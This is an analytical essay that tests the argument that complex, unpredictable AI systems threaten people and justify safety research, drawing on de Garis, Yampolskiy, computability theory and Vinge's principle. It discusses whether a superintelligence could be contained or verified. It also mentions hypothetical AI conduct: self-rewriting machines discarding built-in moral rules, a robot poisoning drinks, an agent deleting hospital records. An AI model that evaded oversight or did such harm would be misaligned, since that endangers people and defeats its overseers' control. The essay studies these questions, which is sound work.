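# Whether Complex AI Systems Threaten Human Safety, and What Justifies a Field of AI Safety Research

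## The argument from complexity to danger, and its terms

AI safety is the research field that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People have given many reasons for having such a field. One of the shortest starts from complexity. A system is complex when it has many parts that interact, so that an observer finds it hard to infer the behaviour of the whole from the parts. AI systems can become so complex that nobody can predict them, the reasoning goes, and a machine that nobody can predict may threaten people, so the threat deserves study. This is the complexity argument. It has been in print, in one form or another, since at least 1990, and it comes apart into four premises:

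1. AI systems can become very complex.
2. A very complex AI system is unpredictable.
3. An unpredictable AI system is potentially threatening to people.
4. A potential threat of this size warrants dedicated research.

If all four premises hold, AI safety research is justified. In premise 2, a system is "unpredictable" to a particular observer if that observer cannot accurately and consistently say in advance what it will do. A different observer may predict the system better, as may the same observer when predicting in less detail.

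### From de Garis to the 2020 report

The first three premises go back to Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who led groups building "artificial brains" in Japan, the United States and China. He calls a machine far more intelligent than any human an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) argued that people could never be sure how advanced artilects would regard them, both because of the machines' "unfathomable complexity" and because they would experiment on their own structure and keep the changes they liked. Such a change might remove whatever moral rules their builders had put in. De Garis accepted that engineers could also build fairly intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he was worried about machines that rewrite themselves. He concluded that hostilities between people and artilects "cannot be excluded" and that philosophers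 needed a new branch of applied ethics to deal with the prospect.

Eleven years later, de Garis (2001) called the argument "Unpredictable Complexity" in his book *The Artilect War*. He imagined humanity splitting into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who want to stop them. He attributed the argument to the Terrans, though he called himself a Cosmist.

The book also attributes the unpredictability to the way artificial brains would have to be built. A human brain has about a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and no engineer could work out by hand how to wire that many so that the result behaves as intended. De Garis thought only one method would work, which he used in his own laboratory and called evolutionary engineering. The engineer makes random changes to a circuit, scores each variant on the task, keeps the best ones and repeats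 the cycle. Since the procedure uses only the score, the circuit can grow more complicated than anything a person could design or follow. De Garis called this "complexity independence" and considered it the method's great advantage. He usually did not try to find out how his own circuits worked. He thought someone patient enough could trace a single circuit step by step, but would learn little that helped in designing the next. He also planned to combine a great many circuits, and by 2008 he was directing a project in China that aimed to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules.

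He has the Cosmists reply that manufacturers could test the early machines in the factory before selling them. The Terrans answer that testing a machine of human intelligence or above might itself be dangerous, because the machine could suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control. Engineers routinely handle what they cannot predict on paper by testing it under safe conditions, so the Terrans need a reason why that would fail here. The reason they give depends on the machine's intelligence rather than its complexity.

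In 2008, de Garis condensed the chapter to a few lines in a conference paper that shares the book's title, *The Artilect War*. In the sentence that later writers picked up, he wrote that artilects will probably come out of evolutionary engineering, which would make their behaviour "so complex as to be unpredictable", and therefore "potentially threatening to human beings". He wrote that Terran politicians should hope the artilects leave the planet and ignore humanity, but should also prepare for the worst, which in this scenario means exterminating the Cosmists before they finish their work.

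Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quoted that sentence in the conclusions of *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). The paper is mainly about a short proof that people cannot predict every decision of a superintelligence (a system that outperforms every human across nearly all intellectual tasks). The de Garis quotation is the last of four from writers who, according to Yampolskiy, had reached similar conclusions. It omits the mention of the Terrans and the opening clause about evolutionary engineering.

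Omitting the attribution to the Terrans matters little, because de Garis had made much the same argument in his own voice in 1990, and in 2001 he called the Terran version very strong and hard to refute. Omitting the clause matters more, because it limits the claim to one way of building machines, in which people select circuits by their score and so will not know what is inside them. Without the clause, the claim is that complexity alone makes machines unpredictable, however they are built. That claim is much broader, and de Garis's reasons do not support it.

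Yampolskiy published the same text for a wider public on the technology website Hacker Noon as *Unpredictability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's staff condensed that version into three paragraphs for *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), a digest of recent papers and articles. Their last sentence introduces premise 4, saying that AI systems can become "complex enough to be potentially threatening to human safety" and that AI safety therefore "warrants investigation". Yampolskiy had instead concluded that unpredictability makes perfectly safe AI permanently impossible, but that researchers can still work towards safer AI because some predictions remain possible. Most of the Institute's summary is about unpredictability, but its last sentence, the only one that states the argument, omits unpredictability and goes directly from complexity to threat.

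Later versions of the argument covered a broader class of machines. In 1990 it applied to machines that rewrite themselves, in 2001 and 2008 to machines that engineers evolve, and by October 2020 to AI systems in general.

### How developers train a model

Today's developers mostly do not evolve their systems as de Garis expected, but his reason for premise 2 still applies more than this difference suggests. The way modern AI models are made helps explain why.

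Programmers write ordinary software line by line. If a tax program rounds down to the nearest euro, somebody wrote an instruction to do so, and a colleague can find and read it. A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. People write the code that runs and trains the network, and they choose its size, its data and the score it should improve. But they do not write the weights, which determine nearly all of the model's behaviour.

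A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts with random numbers as its weights. The training program feeds it a piece of text with the next word hidden, and the model gives every candidate word a probability. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" 2 per cent, the program calculates which way a small change to each weight would have raised that figure. It adjusts all the weights accordingly, then repeats the process with another piece of text. This stage, called pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and, for a leading model, takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody tells the network what a capital city is, but it ends up with weights that make "Paris" likely and that capture many other regularities nobody listed beforehand.

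A second stage, post-training, makes this general text predictor useful. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also reward answers that human raters prefer and, in mathematics and programming, answers that a checking program can confirm. Finally, they connect the model to ordinary software, such as filters for harmful requests, a web browser or a command line. An AI system that uses such tools to take a series of actions towards a goal is called an agent.

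De Garis's evolutionary engineering tries random changes and keeps those that score best, whereas training works out a useful direction for every weight at once, which is far more efficient. Although he picked the wrong technique, he was right about the property that mattered for his argument, complexity independence. Both methods use a score to guide changes, and that score can keep rising whether or not anyone understands how the weights produce it.

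That property means only that developers can build a model without understanding it, which is less than the Terrans wanted to conclude. It does not mean that developers could never come to understand the model, or that they must understand its weights to forecast what it will do. A doctor, for example, can predict a drug's usual effect from trials without knowing how the drug works.

### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

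"Threatening" in premise 3 combines several ideas that people who study floods and storms distinguish. A neighbour's dog illustrates the differences.

A *hazard* is a state or property of a system that can lead to harm, such as a dog's tendency to bite when startled. *Harm* is injury to people, such as a bitten hand, or damage to things they depend on. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, or the things they depend on, are within reach of the hazard. A child playing in the dog's yard is exposed, and a high fence between them would remove that exposure. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a nip is a smaller risk than a one-in-a-hundred chance of a mauling.

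The United Nations' disaster website, PreventionWeb, adds another term, vulnerability, which is how badly an exposed person or thing would be harmed. For example, a dog would probably injure a toddler more than an adult in thick boots. PreventionWeb's *Exposure* defines risk as hazard multiplied by exposure multiplied by vulnerability. Nobody can measure a dog's hazard in units and calculate the result, but multiplying the factors, rather than adding them, means that the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Two typhoons in 2013 illustrate this. Lekima, in October, had winds of around 240 kilometres an hour but hurt nobody, because no people or property lay in its path. Haiyan, in November, reached 315 kilometres an hour and crossed populated land, affecting 11 million people and causing more than 6,000 casualties. Haiyan was the stronger storm, but both were in the highest category, and PreventionWeb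 attributes the difference in outcome to exposure.

A statement of risk also needs a time span. PreventionWeb (2015) notes that disaster specialists normally express risk as the probability of losing lives or property within a given period. "AI is a risk to humanity" gives no period or probability, so a reader can't check it or compare it with anything.

The terms apply fairly easily to AI. A model's ability to find and exploit flaws in software is a hazard. A hospital is exposed if the model can reach its computers over the internet, and a surgery cancelled because of an attack would be a harm. If the same model runs on a machine with no network connection, the hazard remains but nearly all of the exposure is gone.

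Unpredictability is not on this list because it describes what an observer knows about the dog or the model. An unpredictable dog or model may pose a serious hazard or very little. Unpredictability makes risk harder to estimate, and the dispute over premise 3 is about whether it also adds to the danger.

### Two readings of "potentially threatening"

A friend who warns you that the neighbour's dog is potentially dangerous may mean that nobody knows how it behaves with strangers, so a bite can't be ruled out. Or she may mean that it bit two people last year and is reasonably likely to do so again. You would ask the owner about the dog in the first case and keep your children out of the yard in the second.

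Premise 3 is ambiguous in the same way, and de Garis uses both senses in one book. He states the Terrans' main argument very cautiously, saying that humanity "cannot exclude the possibility that a non-negligible risk exists", which is much weaker than claiming that harm is likely. The Terrans scoff at Cosmist attempts to calculate the odds and treat the lack of a number as another reason not to build artilects. A chapter later, however, de Garis invokes Murphy's law and predicts that once artilects are intelligent enough to do something really wrong, sooner or later they will. His examples include a household robot that poisons its owners' drinks.

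He liked to end his talks with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they "might" decide to wipe it out. Audiences usually split between 60–40 and 40–60. People presumably disagreed partly about values, but they may also have interpreted "might" differently, and we can't separate the two from a show of hands.

On the "not ruled out" reading, premise 3 is easy to grant, because if nobody can predict what a powerful machine will do, nobody can promise that it will do no harm. But premise 4 is then hard to defend, since it must hold for threats whose probability nobody knows. A critic can fairly ask why the same rule would not justify a research field for every invention that nobody has proved harmless. On the "reasonably likely" reading, premise 4 is easy to grant, because hardly anyone would refuse to fund research on a reasonably likely threat to human life.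 Premise 3, however, now requires evidence that unpredictable AI systems tend to hurt people, and unpredictability alone does not provide it. Either version could turn out to be sound, but the argument fails if it relies on the first reading for premise 3 and the second for premise 4.

Premises 1 to 3 also don't support the words "of this size", because they don't establish how many people an unpredictable system could hurt, or how badly. De Garis based the scale of the danger on a separate claim. He expected artilects to have mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level, which would make it easy for them to exterminate humanity. Without that claim, the first three premises are just as true of a very complicated billing system that can do nothing worse than issue a wrong invoice.

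How much the weaker reading can justify depends on the proposed response to the threat. The Terrans would kill millions of people to remove a danger they cannot assign a probability to, and "not ruled out" comes nowhere near justifying that. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute asked only for investigation, which is a far smaller step and is also how anyone would find out whether the threat is likely. The weaker reading may well be enough to justify investigation, provided there is some reason to think the harm could be large.

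### What would settle each premise

Premise 1 needs little defence because the largest models are already complex by the definition above. They have many billions of weights that all act on one another's results.

Premise 2 is harder, because the writers in this history support it in different ways. De Garis argued from complexity and the method of construction, so the first question is whether complexity makes behaviour unpredictable, and at what level of detail. Yampolskiy argued from the gap in intelligence between the machine and the person watching it, and his proof has to be examined separately. Developers and outside testers have also been trying for years to forecast the behaviour of real AI systems, and their record is evidence to consider too.

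The main objection to premise 3 is that many unpredictable things are harmless and many deadly things are predictable. Two replies could defend some form of the premise. The first is that complex systems sometimes fail disastrously even though no part of them has a wrong goal, as industrial accidents show. The second is that an AI system might combine unpredictability with the abilities, goals and access that would make it a serious hazard to people.

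Premise 4 contains two claims that are easy to confuse, though someone could accept the first and reject the second. The first is that a possible danger of uncertain probability can justify research. The second is that this research needs its own field, even though computer security, safety engineering and the rest of computer science already exist.

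## Whether complexity makes behaviour unpredictable

De Garis inferred "unpredictable" from "complex" in half a sentence. Whether that inference holds depends on what "complex" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of "complex"

Counting parts is the simplest way to define complexity, but it is incomplete, because it makes a sandcastle, with its millions of grains, far more complex than a wristwatch.

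Computer scientists often use "complexity" to mean the length of the shortest set of instructions that would reproduce something exactly. They call this Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million sevens is simple in this sense, because "print 7 a million times" reproduces it. The results of a million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly can't be reproduced by instructions much shorter than the full list. Although nobody can predict the next roll, we can still predict that each digit will turn up about 100,000 times, give or take a few hundred.

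Complexity can also mean the amount of computing it takes to get an answer. The trillionth decimal digit of pi has a short description and only one correct value, but a computer needs a great many steps to find it.

The remaining meaning of complexity is interaction. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system complex if it has many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", which makes the whole hard to infer from the parts. Premise 1 of the complexity argument uses nearly the same definition.

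Simon's definition of complexity, under which a complex system is hard to predict from its parts, gives premise 2 some support. But observers can predict a system in other ways. A dog's owner knows that it will run to the door when the bell rings, although nobody could work this out from its nerve cells.

Some engineers use an even stricter definition. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) call a system complex only if its parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted by considering those parts and their interactions. Premise 2 is then true almost by definition, at least for prediction from the parts, but premise 1 becomes much harder to establish. Pointing to a model's billions of weights is no longer enough. Someone has to show that the model's behaviour cannot be predicted from them, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

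### The case that AI is complex

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) attributes to AI five properties of complex systems such as insect colonies, cities and financial markets. The first is nonlinear growth, as in the computing power used to train models, which rose on average four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. The second is emergence, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could pick up a new task from a few examples although smaller models of similar design could not. The third is feedback loops, which form when a prediction changes what it predicts, as when an algorithm's forecast of house prices moves those prices, which then feed into the next forecast. The fourth is cascades, which occur when a defect in one widely used model spreads to the many products built on it. The fifth is tail risk, the chance of a rare event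 with very large consequences, such as a faulty AI controller at a wastewater treatment plant releasing untreated effluent and poisoning marine life.

Kolt and colleagues hold that complex systems entail "inherent unpredictability", but their list supports a weaker claim. Growth of four- to fivefold a year for fourteen years is steep but steady, so a forecaster could have extrapolated it. Some feedback loops make a system easier to predict, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Cascades and tail risks depend heavily on what people have connected a model to, and Kolt and colleagues themselves expect less severe risks from AI in closed environments. Disaster specialists would call much of this exposure, and an engineer can change it without changing the model.

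### A simple rule that defeats prediction

A simple system can be unpredictable. One example is the logistic map, which uses only basic arithmetic to replace a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x), again and again. Starting from 0.3, it gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376, and so on.

Now suppose that somebody measured the starting value slightly wrong, and it was really 0.300001.

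| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

On average, the gap roughly doubles at each step, and after twenty steps it fills most of the range. Better measurement helps very little, because halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only one step. Predicting the hundredth value therefore requires about thirty correct decimals at the start. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to tiny differences chaos. The map is simple in all four senses, since the rule has one variable and one line of description, and each step takes a moment to compute.

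It is easy to predict how often the same map produces values in a given range. Write the starting value as sin²θ for some angle θ. The rule doubles the angle each time, so the value after n steps is sin²(2<sup>n</sup>θ). This doubling is why errors double. For almost every starting value, it also spreads the angles evenly once they are folded back into the range from 0 to 90 degrees. (One exception is 0.75, which the rule sends to itself.) Since the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, x is below 0.25 exactly when the folded angle is below 30 degrees. That is a third of the range, so in the long run x spends a third of its time below 0.25. Seven of the first twenty values from 0.3 are below 0.25, and nine of the first twenty from 0.300001. Someone who cannot predict x at step 1,000 can still estimate the probability that it will be below 0.25 as one third.

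### When many parts are easier than one

A gas has an enormous number of parts and is predictable in much the same way. An office room contains about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules of air, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one follows a chaotic path that nobody could forecast beyond a few collisions. Yet we can safely predict that the air won't all move to the left half of the room. If each molecule is equally likely to be in either half, the share on the left will typically differ from 50 per cent by about one part in three trillion. This typical relative deviation is one divided by the square root of the number of molecules, so forecasts of how the air divides become more accurate as the number of molecules grows.

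That calculation assumes that the molecules' positions are nearly independent, so that deviations cancel. Deviations cancel much less among stock traders who copy one another, which is why Simon's sense of complexity matters more for prediction than the number of parts does. A million copies of one AI model are also far from independent, because they all have the same weights. If an unusual request makes one copy fail, it will probably make the others fail too, and Kolt and colleagues warn that failures of widely shared models may be correlated for this reason.

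### Computational irreducibility

With an accurate enough starting value, the formula for the logistic map gives the value at step 1,000 without working through the 999 steps before it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, suggested that many natural systems have no such shortcut. Such systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the fastest way to find their state after a million steps is to work through all million. He saw this as the root of our apparent inability to understand complex systems.

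An observer who has a copy of an irreducible system can still predict its behaviour by running the copy first. Developers have a copy of their model and can test it on any input before releasing it. They can't know which inputs it will receive once released, but that is ignorance about the users as much as about the model.

An observer may also be content with a less detailed prediction. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata made of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks, threw away part of the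 information in each block, and looked for a second automaton that would always match what was left. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

Sometimes the second automaton was much easier to predict. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if the observer divides the row into blocks of three cells and records only whether each block is all 1s, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays full only if it and both its neighbours were full before. Stretches of 1s therefore shrink from both ends, and a stretch of thirty is gone after fifteen steps, whatever the pattern around it.

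However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof. It can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found an easy but trivial forecast for it, which is that the sequence 01010 may appear in the starting row but never appears again. To get a more useful forecast from a provably irreducible system, they had to build one by pairing rule 110 with rule 128 and then ignoring the rule 110 half. They could not find a coarse description for sixteen of the 256 rules, and they did not know whether more computing power would have helped. An irreducible system can therefore have a predictable coarse level, but it may not have a useful one.

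For safety, the coarse level has to be one at which harm would be visible. Rueß and Burton give the example of an automatic emergency brake. Its engineers need to show that, from any state on their list of safe states, the brake takes the car to another safe state. This requires much less prediction than forecasting every command the brake will send, although open roads produce situations that nobody put on the list. Averages are less useful when a single act could cause the harm. A forecast that an agent will complete 99.9 per cent of its tasks correctly could be accurate without showing that the agent will delete a hospital's records in one of the remaining tasks.

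### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, seems to offer a stronger case for premise 2. The halting problem is to find a method that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

To prove this, suppose someone had written such a checker. A programmer could then write a program called Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker returns "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if the checker returns "runs for ever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong about Contrary either way, so it does not work for every program.

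In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost everything that a program might do. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Never sends an email" is an example, and a sketch of the proof goes like this:

1. A program that loops silently for ever never sends an email. Another program, Mailer, sends one.
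2. Take any program P, and write a combined program that first runs P silently and then, if P stops, runs Mailer.
3. If P stops, the combined program sends an email. If P runs for ever, it never does.
4. A method that could decide "never sends an email" for every program would therefore decide whether any P stops, which Turing proved impossible.

The same construction works for other properties, but only properties of behaviour, with a suitable program in Mailer's place. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a checker can easily decide structural questions, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, but safety concerns what a system does.

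Watching a running program can prove that it has broken a prohibition, but not that it never will. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who must keep programs from opening a safe. Anyone watching can see when a program opens it, but a program that has run for a thousand steps without doing so might still open it on the next. One of his examples is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, there is no such number. Mathematicians had found none below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so nobody knew whether the program was safe. The program is only a few lines long, and a proof of the conjecture would make its behaviour predictable without any change to its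 code.

### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved far larger programs correct, including an operating system.

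Programmers can also write code that others can check, and a verifier can reject any program it cannot prove safe. Some operating systems already use such a verifier for extensions. It also rejects some harmless programs. Rice's theorem implies that any verifier of this kind must do so if programs can be arbitrary, but this is acceptable for most purposes.

The impossible cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed 30 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Random instructions are a poor model of a trained AI system, so we can infer little about real systems from these rates. They do show that the programs used to prove the theorem are unusual. Contrary was written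 to defeat the checker, and a program written against a particular checker will defeat it every time. Whether an AI system would write such programs depends on its abilities and goals, and can't be determined from its complexity.

In one result, complexity itself limits what can be verified. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures a case's complexity by the length of its shortest description and proves that no fixed verifier can certify every rule-abiding case if that length has no limit. A related theorem by Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook fails to clear some safe program of about the same length as the rulebook. So a verifier of fixed size will miss some safe programs as the programs get longer. But a long program can still be easy to verify. A verifier could immediately clear a program that prints "OK" and ignores a million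 random digits stored after that instruction, even though the program's shortest description is very long.

### Whether anyone could contain a superintelligence

The best-known use of these theorems in AI safety is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They suppose there is a function called Harm, which takes any program and its input and always correctly determines whether running the program will harm people. They then write a two-line program that runs some program T on some input and then runs a routine that harms people. This program harms people exactly when T stops. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

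To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that the state of the world, which it takes as input, could contain any program. Deciding in advance whether the machine will do harm would then require solving the halting problem, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable". The Max Planck Society announced the result to the public under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a stronger claim than the result itself.

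The proof applies to any system that can run any program, whether or not the system is complex or superintelligent. A web browser can do this given enough memory, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee, and are confident for practical purposes that they are not in one of the bad cases. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but not because of the theorem. They write that the theorem implies a guard will have an error rate that may be arbitrarily small but will not be zero.

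Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the guard must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A guard that may also block harmless runs can prevent every harmful one by leaving the machine switched off, so the useful question is how many harmless runs a cautious guard would have to block. Pérez-Acle shows that a guard can succeed whenever there is a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must block.

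CSER objects to the assumption as well. Engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and the problems that people want solved are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that epidemics, poverty and climate change require machines too general for the restricted programs that today's verification techniques can handle. They assert this rather than show it, but the assumption has since become more realistic, because developers now freely give agents command lines, which let them run any program they write. A gatekeeper could still examine each program before it runs, but how much useful work would then be lost is an engineering question that no theorem has settled.

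A version of the claim recurs in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show "irreducible and unpredictable behavior". The article's own experiments show why this needs qualifying. The team had language models debate ten ethical questions while a person or another model tried to provoke them, and analysed 1,029 comments. The commercial models consistently drifted back to a positive tone and seldom changed their opinions. Anyone who had watched a few debates could therefore have forecast how the next would go, though not the exact wording of the comments.

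### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Real computers have limited memory, and the halting problem concerns programs with no such limit. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always stop. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that an ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size. A checker could in principle try every input. A language model that produces one word after another might go on indefinitely, so developers cap the number of steps, and they could cap an agent's steps the same way.

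Checking every possible prompt is feasible only in principle. A prompt of 38 characters, stored at eight bits each, has about 3 × 10<sup>91</sup> possible versions, many more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to build systems from parts that already have proofs, or to add a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless default. The filter makes the guarantee easy to prove, but someone must still define "unacceptable" precisely enough for a program to test, which Melo and colleagues admit is the main difficulty.

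Gumbau Mezquita replies that limits of this kind protect only a system that does not change. He grants that a verifier can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though this might take an impractical amount of computing. But he uses Rice's theorem to prove that if a system can rewrite itself without restriction, no algorithm can determine in general whether the next version will still be safe. Computability theory supports his argument most strongly for such self-rewriting machines, which de Garis described in 1990. The proof rules out only a general method, so engineers could still require each change to come with a proof that a simple program can check, and reject any change that lacks one. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system restricted in this way is no longer fully general, which is true in his technical sense but does not establish that it would be less useful.

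Today's models are hard to check for a more ordinary reason than any of these theorems. CSER's advice to write code that others can check does not help with a model's weights, which come from training rather than from a programmer. Training also does not reward a model for being easy to check unless developers find a way to make it do so.

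## Whether a more intelligent machine can be predicted

Unlike the arguments from complexity, Yampolskiy's proof would apply equally to a machine of simple design, provided the machine outperformed every human.

It is a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the intended conclusion and derives something impossible. Yampolskiy reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
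2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who makes the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person, so the supposition in step 1 must be false.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's actions, even if they know its final goals.

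### How much the proof rules out

Step 3 works only if the person can predict every decision, and predicting a few is much easier. *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019), a blog post about a statistical model of chess players, notes that we expect any player to find a forced recapture or a checkmate in one move. A beginner watching a champion can foresee those moves without being nearly as good. The proof therefore shows only that a person will get at least one decision wrong, which could mean one in a thousand or nearly all of them. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict better than chance, though he expects their forecasts to be worst for superintelligence in unfamiliar domains.

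Nobody can predict every decision of a less intelligent agent either, such as a five-year-old. Yampolskiy drew on several blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that predicting an opponent's exact moves requires predicting their mistakes, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. The statistical model in *Predicting Chess and Horses* also has difficulty predicting mistakes. It uses a computer's evaluation of each position and treats the computer's top choice as the most likely move for every player, even the weakest. But that move is often far from certain, and weak players often play worse ones.

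Superior intelligence affects which predictions are wrong. If you mispredicted a chess program only when your predicted move was just as good as its actual move, you could play as well as the program by playing your predictions. So if the program is stronger than you, some of its unexpected moves must be better than the ones you predicted. A five-year-old can also surprise you, but the child's surprising choices need not be better than the ones you expected.

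The proof also assumes that the person has no help. *Four Data Science Curveballs*, a set of lecture slides on chess data, notes that chess programs are now far stronger than all human players, even on ordinary hardware. A beginner with a laptop can run a copy of such a program with the same position and settings and usually learn its next move in advance, without becoming a stronger player. The beginner and the laptop together may well be as good as the program, but this is consistent with the definition of superintelligence, which compares the machine with people, not with people who have a copy of it.

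A copy helps only if the forecaster knows which inputs the original will receive and the copy runs fast enough. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, examined about 200 million positions a second. A person working through one position a second on paper would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

Finally, people often don't need to predict an answer, because recognising a good one is easier than finding it. Most of us would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but could check in under a minute that 83 and 97 do. Someone who approves a machine's proposals before it acts on them can reject a bad one without having foreseen it. This works only if the machine waits for approval and the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one.

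### Vinge's principle

The idea behind the proof is older and comes from fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't know what a far more intelligent character would do without being that intelligent too.

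*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, turns this into a claim about machines. It states that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play, at least "without machine aid". Those two conditions avoid most of the objections to Yampolskiy's shorter proof, and limiting the claim to exact moves avoids another.

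Noughts and crosses shows why the first condition matters. An adult who knows the basic strategy plays perfectly, so a superintelligence could at best draw. *Rich domain*, a related article, calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies and its known rules don't let us easily rule out particular events. Chess meets the first of these criteria for human players, and the real world meets both.

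A defensible version of Yampolskiy's conclusion is that when a machine outperforms every person in a rich domain, no unaided person can foresee all of its decisions, and the ones they miss will include some that make it better than people. This supports premise 2 for individual decisions, but it gives no reason to think that their consequences are equally hard to foresee.

### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

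Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, describes what he could predict about a game against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He could guess that Kasparov would prefer a sensible opening to a silly one and would not allow a checkmate on the next move. He could guess less confidently that Kasparov would not leave his queen open to capture, since Kasparov might have a reason for the sacrifice that Yudkowsky had missed. He could be almost sure that Kasparov would win.

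Yudkowsky then imagines a second opponent, a computer that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's legal moves in that position. At every turn, he would make exactly the same forecast for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer.

For example, suppose Yudkowsky always gives a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that look like blunders. Over forty moves, the random player has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>) of making at least one of these moves, most of which will be real blunders. Kasparov might make them just as often, but nearly always because he has seen something that Yudkowsky hasn't. A list of probabilities for the next move leaves out the reason for the move, and that reason determines how the game goes.

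Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the term for the state of mind in which we become less sure of a program's exact actions, but more sure of the outcome, as we come to think the program is more intelligent. The article rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds superior to our own.

In a second post, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives an example that doesn't involve a contest. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but even before getting into the car he can predict that they will arrive. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and can drive.

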